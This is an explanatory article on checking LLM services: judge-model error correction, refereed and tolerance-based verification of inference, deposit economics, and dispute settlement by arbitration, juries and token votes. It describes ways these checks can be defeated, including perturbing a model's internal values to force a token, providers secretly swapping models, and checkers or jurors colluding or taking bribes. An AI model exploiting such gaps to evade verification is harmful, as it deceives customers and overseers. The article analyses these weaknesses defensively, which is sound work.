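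Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers of similar quality, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict, and for one task the figure reached 56%. Some of this variation may be position bias, because the order of the answers also changed at random between runs. A majority vote of 11 runs was enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

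These variations matter most when services have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical score difference between neighbouring models in its ranking.

Temperature 0 makes verdicts more stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. In tests by Norman and colleagues at temperature 0, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with a test-retest score of 0.992, but also had the strongest position bias. Taking the majority of several sampled verdicts can be more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that when Qwen3-32B looked for factual errors in summaries, it was right 80.6% of the time with a majority of three runs and 79.2% without sampling.

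Human raters also vary in how they score. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), raters' average scores for speech clarity ranged from 3.74 to 4.85. The paper argues that a model is more consistent because it doesn't get tired or gradually change its reading of the rubric, but stresses that this concerns stability, not accuracy.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

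Suppose the judge model accepts 60% of the association's summaries. To find out what that means, the association needs a calibration set, which consists of summaries that both the lawyers and the judge have rated. Suppose it shows that the judge accepts 90% of the summaries the lawyers call good (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and rejects 70% of those they call bad (its specificity, $q_0$). If the true share of good summaries is $\theta$, the judge's pass rate $p$ should be

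$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.6 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.5$$

So only half of the summaries are good. With 100 summaries, the numbers are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 good summaries | 45 | 5 |
| 50 bad summaries | 15 | 35 |

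Lee, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same error rates to show that the uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. This judge's is too high if fewer than 75% of the summaries are good, and too low if more are.

The correction applies to the service as a whole and cannot show whether the judge is right about a particular summary. Of the 60 summaries the judge accepts, 15 are bad, so an accepted summary still has a one-in-four chance of being bad.

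### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The association knows the judge's error rates only from a limited number of summaries. With $n$ for the number of summaries that only the judge has rated, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the numbers of good and bad ones in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

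If the judge rates 1,000 summaries and the calibration set has 100 of each kind, the 95% interval is about 40% to 60%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 57% to 63%, which excludes the corrected figure. Having the judge rate a million summaries would narrow the corrected interval only to 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 summaries the lawyers rated. If the calibration set had only 20 of each kind, the corrected interval would widen to 29% to 71%.

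The association could also skip the judge. If the lawyers rated 200 randomly chosen summaries and found half of them good, the interval would be 43% to 57%, narrower than with the judge and the same number of human ratings. Lee and colleagues found that, even in the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbots was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

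A judge becomes more attractive if the association can reuse one calibration set across many audits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of reviewers' comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that error rates are the same for all pairs, as the paper acknowledges.

### When the correction fails

A judge that accepts 60% of good summaries and 60% of bad ones provides no information about quality. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero. As the sum approaches 1, small errors in the formula's inputs cause large errors in its result.

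The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge accepts only 20% of the summaries, the same error rates give a corrected share of −17%. A judge that accepts 30% of bad summaries should accept at least 30% of any large set, so the measured rates must be wrong for these summaries. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three negative examples for one dataset, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%.

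Wrong results are more dangerous when they look plausible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one calibration set for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a single pair of error rates didn't fit both.

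Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works if the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's test, those rates differed between the two models. They could also change if the provider secretly switched to a cheaper model after the association had built its calibration set. The cheaper model's mistakes might be harder for the judge to detect, which would make the corrected figure too high. The association should therefore have the lawyers rate some recent summaries in every audit and check whether the error rates have changed.

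Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of the lawyers' ratings of the service's own summaries and uses the judge only to adjust it. It relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. In the biology test it at least put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points. Fiedler therefore recommends making weaker claims when a judge is this bad, whatever the method.

None of these methods can correct the lawyers' verdicts. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the right verdict or have a rule for settling disagreements. If four lawyers in ten would accept a summary that omits the penalty, the judge's "error rate" on such summaries depends on which lawyers the association asked.

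### Proving that a verdict was given

A judge model's verdict is the output of a language model, so the same methods can verify how the judge produced it. A signed receipt can record the summary, the rubric and the verdict, an auditor can replay the run, and a cryptographic proof can show that a committed model produced the verdict. If the provider has to fix the seed and the number of runs in advance, these methods stop it from running the judge ten times and publishing only the best score.

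Proving that a judge model ran as claimed doesn't make its verdict right. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, an exact replay will reproduce that bias. If the rubric has no criterion for the penalty, the judge may give the customer's summary full marks, and the proof that it gave that score will still be valid.

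## Settling disputes over computation and over quality

If the customer complains and the provider refuses a refund, somebody has to decide who is right. The customer might claim that the provider stopped processing the lease at page 30, or that it processed all 40 pages and still wrote a bad summary. A third party can settle a dispute over the missing pages by recomputing a small part of the work. For a dispute over quality, the two sides have to agree on whose judgement to accept, because recomputing the work would not show whether the summary is good.

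### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose two companies run the same request with the same seed and return different summaries. Under refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs, a referee doesn't have to rerun the whole request to identify a company that made a mistake. If both companies started from the same data and ended with different results, they must have diverged at some step, and the referee needs to check only that step.

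Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the method to machine learning. They describe it mainly for training but note that it also works for inference. For a 1,000-token summary, it could go like this:

1. Each company sends hashes of its intermediate results after every 100 tokens. The hashes match at token 300 and differ at token 400.
2. The companies send hashes for every tenth token in that range and then for single tokens, which shows that they diverged at token 347.
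3. Producing that token took thousands of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The companies send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each one, and the referee finds the earliest operation that differs.
4. The referee decides which version of that operation is right.

The referee often doesn't have to calculate anything. If the companies list different operations, the referee compares them with the agreed model. If they used different weights, a Merkle proof shows which weights belong to the committed model. The referee repeats the operation only if the companies agree on the inputs but report different outputs. For example, if the weights 2 and 5 multiply the inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 26, and a company that reported 27 loses. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

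The referee accepts the right result as long as one company is honest. If both return the same wrong summary, there is no dispute. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. Two companies with the same owner therefore offer little protection.

Running every request twice at least doubles the computation. The companies also need bit-for-bit identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on different GPUs. On A100 GPUs, the kernels took 58% more time for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% more for one with 8 billion. They supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU.

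### Disputes within a tolerance

EigenAI's exact replay avoids numerical noise by requiring the same type of GPU. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead allows honest results to differ slightly. The provider runs the request once, posts a commitment to the answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands.

A challenger who reruns the request and finds a difference larger than the tolerance can start a dispute. In each round, the provider divides the disputed computation into slices, and the challenger picks the earliest slice whose output is outside the tolerance. They continue until one operation is left and both agree on its inputs.

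One way to judge that operation is to calculate how large its rounding error could be. For a sum of $n$ numbers $x_i$, with $s$ for the exact sum and $\hat{s}$ for the computed one,

$$|\hat{s}-s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers. If the operation adds 4,096 numbers that are each 1 or −1, the bound is about 1.0. Real errors are far smaller because most of them cancel out, and a dishonest provider could exploit the gap. TAO therefore uses a tighter bound, about 0.06 in this example, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the rounding errors are independent.

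If the output is within this bound but the challenger still objects, a committee repeats the operation and votes. To set the committee's limits, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and tripled the largest differences they found. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

The researchers tested each set of limits by altering a model's internal values to force a different next token without exceeding them. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate depended on how unlikely the target token was:

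| Limits | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 6.4% to 12.6% |
| Tighter bound | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Committee's limits | 0% |

The committee's limits raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A different kind of attack might do better. The committee's verdict is reliable only if most of its members are honest.

A dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds, and the challenger did 46% to 100% as much computation as the original run. Blockchain fees were about ten times those for posting an undisputed answer. Without a dispute, the required settings slowed the model by 0.3%. But these tests covered the prediction of a single token with 32-bit numbers. For a whole summary, the two sides would also have to find the token where they diverged and agree on a rule for near ties. Yao and colleagues propose this but did not test it.

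### Assigned checkers and random samples

TAO's disputes depend on somebody choosing to rerun the request. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns several checkers to each request at random. The provider commits to its hidden states as it generates the text. Each checker then reads the finished text in a single pass and commits to its own hidden states for the last token. After the checkers have committed, a verifiable random function chooses which values from those hidden states they must reveal. A smart contract compares these with the provider's values, allowing for numerical noise, and a majority of the checkers decides whether to accept the answer. A checker that skipped the computation can reveal only guesses, and a few dozen random samples would almost certainly expose them.

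In tests on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the method caught 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. Wang and colleagues put the overhead at 0.78% of inference time in one place and 3.5% of the total delay in another. Their timings support the higher figure, since checking and recording the result took 48 milliseconds and producing the answer took 1,278. The lease would be a less favourable case, as with other single-pass checks. The check also tests for the token with the highest logit, so a summary written at temperature 0.8 would need a shared seed.

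If 40% of all checkers are dishonest, they can outvote the honest ones on 35% of random panels of three. A provider whose answer is rejected can appeal once, to a larger panel. In the paper's example, the provider loses 2 units if it accepts the rejection, gains 6 if an appeal succeeds and loses 10 if the appeal fails, so appealing is worthwhile only if success is more likely than failure. If 60% of checkers are honest, the paper's formula requires 231 checkers on the larger panel to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%. In the example, nobody is rewarded for appealing against a wrongly accepted answer.

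### How large a deposit makes honesty pay

Suppose the payment $P$ for a summary is \$0.012, the computation costs the provider $C$ = \$0.01, and an auditor checks a share $q$ of all requests. An honest provider earns $P - C$. A provider that returns made-up text spends almost nothing, but if the auditor catches it, it loses the payment and its deposit $S$. It therefore earns $P - q(P+S)$ on average. Honesty pays more if

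$$q(P+S) > C$$

With $q$ at 1%, payment and deposit together must exceed \$1, so the deposit must exceed about \$0.99, or 82 times the payment. More frequent checks reduce the deposit. If a check costs as much as the original computation, the figures are:

| Requests checked | Deposit needed | Checking cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$0.988 | \$0.0001 |
| 5% | \$0.188 | \$0.0005 |
| 10% | \$0.088 | \$0.0010 |
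| 50% | \$0.008 | \$0.0050 |

The provider needs a separate deposit for every request that is still open to challenge. If one \$0.99 deposit covered 1,000 requests, the provider could save \$10 by cheating on all of them and lose only the deposit and about ten payments.

Checks also make mistakes. If they miss a share $m$ of cheating and wrongly flag a share $f$ of honest work, the condition becomes

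$$q(1-m-f)(P+S) > C$$

With VeriLLM's error rates, the deposit rises only to about \$1.01. An honest provider would lose about \$0.0002 per request to false alarms, a tenth of its profit. But if the false-alarm rate exceeded about 17%, any deposit large enough to deter cheating would cost an honest provider its entire profit.

### Checkers who stop checking

A checker who depends on rewards for catching dishonest answers loses money when too few answers are dishonest. Suppose a check costs \$0.01 and a successful challenger receives half of a \$1 deposit. The checker breaks even if 2% of answers are dishonest. If the deposit deters enough cheating to push the share below 2%, checkers lose money and stop, and cheating becomes profitable again. Luu and colleagues described this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, in 2015.

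Yao and colleagues show that a challenger profits from disputing a result when the provider has cheated. Their calculation leaves out the cost of rerunning honest answers to find a dishonest one. TAO also includes random audits funded by users' fees, so the audits can continue when nobody cheats.

The same problem affects optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions outside a blockchain and accept the results unless somebody objects. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, point out that checkers typically earn nothing when the results are correct. On Arbitrum, a large rollup, they must also lock up at least 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) to take part in a dispute. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing checkers at random and fining those that respond wrongly or late.

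Paying for every check creates another problem, because one operator can do the computation once and collect rewards under many names. If the computation costs $c$ and each name costs $d$, Anchuri and colleagues calculate that rewards can support at most $1 + 2d/c$ independent operators with one name each, unless the total reward shrinks as names are added. For Arbitrum, they estimated this limit at two operators with the default settings, and at 29 with a longer, and therefore more expensive, proof behind each name.

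A dishonest provider can also challenge itself from another account and win back its deposit if the whole deposit goes to one challenger. Destroying half of the deposit means the provider loses money by doing this, but it must then deposit about \$1.98 instead of \$0.99 for the same deterrent. Lee, Nguyen and Lee proved that if only one challenger can win and the provider controls the order of challenges, honest challengers can always end up losing money (*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, 2025). Dividing the reward among all successful challengers can work if the deposit is large enough to cover their costs.

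### Who decides about quality

A contract can name an arbitrator, or an institution that appoints one, to settle disputes over quality. Both sides submit evidence, and the arbitrator gives a binding decision, usually with reasons. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce such decisions under the New York Convention. They can set a decision aside for fraud or an unfair procedure, but generally not because the arbitrator misjudged the facts. Arbitration can fail if one side corrupts the evidence. In 2017, arbitrators awarded the company P&ID \$6.6 billion against Nigeria, and interest later brought the total to about \$11 billion. In 2023, the English High Court found that P&ID had obtained the award by fraud.

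Kleros, a blockchain-based court, draws jurors at random from people who deposit its token, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and part of the minority's deposits. The losing side can pay to appeal to a larger jury, which typically grows from 3 jurors to 7 and then 15.

Rewarding the majority makes possible a bribe that Vitalik Buterin described in 2015. Suppose jurors earn \$10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises \$11 to anyone who votes for the wrong side, but only if that side loses. A vote for the wrong side now earns \$10 if it wins and \$11 if it loses, so it always pays more than an honest vote. If all the jurors take the offer, the wrong side wins and the briber pays nothing. Appeals make this riskier for the briber, who has to persuade each larger jury too.

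UMA settles questions for betting markets such as Polymarket. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless another person disputes it within a set period, typically two hours. A dispute can lead to a vote by UMA token holders rather than a jury, with each person's vote weighted by how many tokens they have deposited. Nobody can appeal the result to a higher body. In March 2025, UMA voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although Ukraine and the United States had not signed one. According to press reports, one holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted users' expectations but did not refund them.

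GenLayer uses language models to make the decision. One member of a small random panel proposes a result, and the others use their own models to judge whether it is acceptable under a rule in the contract. For example, the rule might treat "the summary omits an important cost" and "the summary should have mentioned the penalty" as equivalent verdicts. Anyone who puts down a deposit can appeal to a larger panel.

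ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for AI agents, only records verdicts. An agent's operator names a validator and posts a hash of the work, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100, with an optional link to its evidence. The operator can choose a lenient validator. The standard leaves fees, penalties and appeals to others. According to the standard, registration does not guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work.

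### Paying for honest opinions without a known answer

Kleros and UMA reward people for agreeing with others, which is not the same as rewarding honesty. Peer prediction tries to close this gap by paying for reports that help to predict other people's reports. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give an example with two possible opinions. Applied to two lawyers who rate summaries, its probabilities are:

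| | Lawyer B accepts | Lawyer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A accepts | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Lawyer A rejects | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If each lawyer earns \$1 for agreeing with the other, honest lawyers earn \$0.70 on average, while lawyers who always answer "acceptable" earn \$1 without reading anything. A method by Dasgupta and Ghosh removes this advantage by having the lawyers rate several summaries. Each lawyer earns \$1 for agreeing on a shared summary, but loses \$1 if their verdict on a second summary matches the colleague's verdict on a third. Honest lawyers agree on the same summary 70% of the time and on unrelated summaries 50.5% of the time, so they earn \$0.195 on average, while lawyers who always answer "acceptable" earn nothing.

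The empty answers can still be an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If lawyer B always says "acceptable", lawyer A earns zero on average whether or not A reads the summaries, and reading takes work. Lawyers who communicate can earn more than they would for honest work by agreeing to report something irrelevant. If half the summaries are longer than 500 words, and both lawyers reject exactly those, they always agree on a shared summary and agree on unrelated ones half the time, so each earns \$0.50. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite a proposal to check some reports against the truth.

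The method also assumes that the tasks are similar and independent, and that the raters care only about the payment, which may not hold for a lawyer who works for the landlords' association. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the original version of peer prediction, by Miller and colleagues, also required its designer to know the raters' shared expectations about how opinions are distributed, and that some dishonest equilibria paid more than honesty.

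Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, collects these expectations from the raters. Each lawyer gives a verdict and predicts how many others will give each verdict. With $x_k$ for the actual share that chose verdict $k$ and $y_k$ for the geometric average of the predicted shares, a verdict earns

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

Suppose the lawyers predict, on average, that 25% of them will reject the summary and 75% will accept it, but 40% reject it and 60% accept it. Each rejection then scores 0.47 and each acceptance scores −0.22. The minority scores higher because its view is more common than the lawyers predicted. Lawyers also earn points for accurate predictions.

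This rule rewards honest answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A lawyer who thinks the penalty is essential expects more colleagues to agree than other lawyers do, and so expects "reject" to be more common than the group predicts. The proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same expectations and update them rationally. Even then, they could all agree to accept every summary and predict that everyone will do so. Their predictions would then be perfect even though their verdicts revealed nothing about quality.

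*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A model's answer scores well if it helps another model, the expert, predict a third model's answer. The expert can be weak; training with one of only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. The paper also extends the theory to models with different expectations, but only for large groups. If the paper's two measures of variation are both 1 and the tolerated gain from dishonesty is 0.1, a yes-or-no question would need about 1,300 participants and the same number of experts for 95% confidence.

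Peer prediction is better suited to checking computation than to judging quality, because honest checkers who run the same model get almost the same numbers, and those numbers are hard to guess. VeriLLM's payments draw on *It Takes Two* (2024), which applies peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma.

### Why more judges may add little

An appeal to a larger panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If $n$ judges are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

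$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between the models was 0.391, so they were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 people as an error, so some errors may reflect legitimate disagreement.

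At this correlation, a panel of five models is equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and a panel of eleven is equivalent to 2.2. Adding more similar models could never raise the total to 2.6.

Legal questions show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a voting rule can't identify which one.

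Choosing judges from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models in general. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

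A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes on the same data. But its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. Independence therefore isn't enough if the added judges are poor. Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose the voting rule.

### The lease complaint in each procedure

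Suppose the service uses a public model under TAO's rules, and the customer claims the provider cut the lease at page 30. A challenger runs all 40 pages with the recorded seed. The two runs differ from the start because the provider's input is shorter. The signed receipt contains the hash of the full lease, so the referee can tell which input is right without repeating any arithmetic, and the provider loses its deposit. If the provider had processed every page correctly, the challenger would lose instead.

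But the customer noticed the omission only months later. By then, the challenge period would probably have ended and the provider would have its deposit back. The contract could have helped this customer only if the period had been much longer or someone else had checked the summary in time.

Even if the computation was correct, the customer can claim that the summary was bad. An arbitrator with experience in housing law could read page 34, ask what the customer had requested and explain the decision. The arbitrator's fee would be far higher than the price of the summary, so arbitration makes sense only if the customer also claims compensation for the penalty, which could be two months' rent, and the contract allows such claims.

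A Kleros jury would be cheaper. Suppose 60% of potential jurors think the summary should have mentioned the penalty. If they vote independently, the customer has a 65% chance of winning with three jurors, 71% with seven and 79% with fifteen. Appeals make the result follow the majority view more reliably, but the other 40% may have good reasons for their opinion. Jurors also earn money for predicting each other's votes, so some may vote without reading the lease.

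On GenLayer, a panel of models could compare the summary with all 40 pages at low cost. The panel would probably find the missing clause, but if the models all accept short summaries that leave out penalties, a larger panel is likely to reach the same verdict.

Under ERC-8004, the provider could ask a validator of its choice to assess the service that wrote the summary. If the validator records a score of 85, the customer can confirm who gave the score and which text it applies to. The standard gives the customer no way to challenge that score or get a refund.
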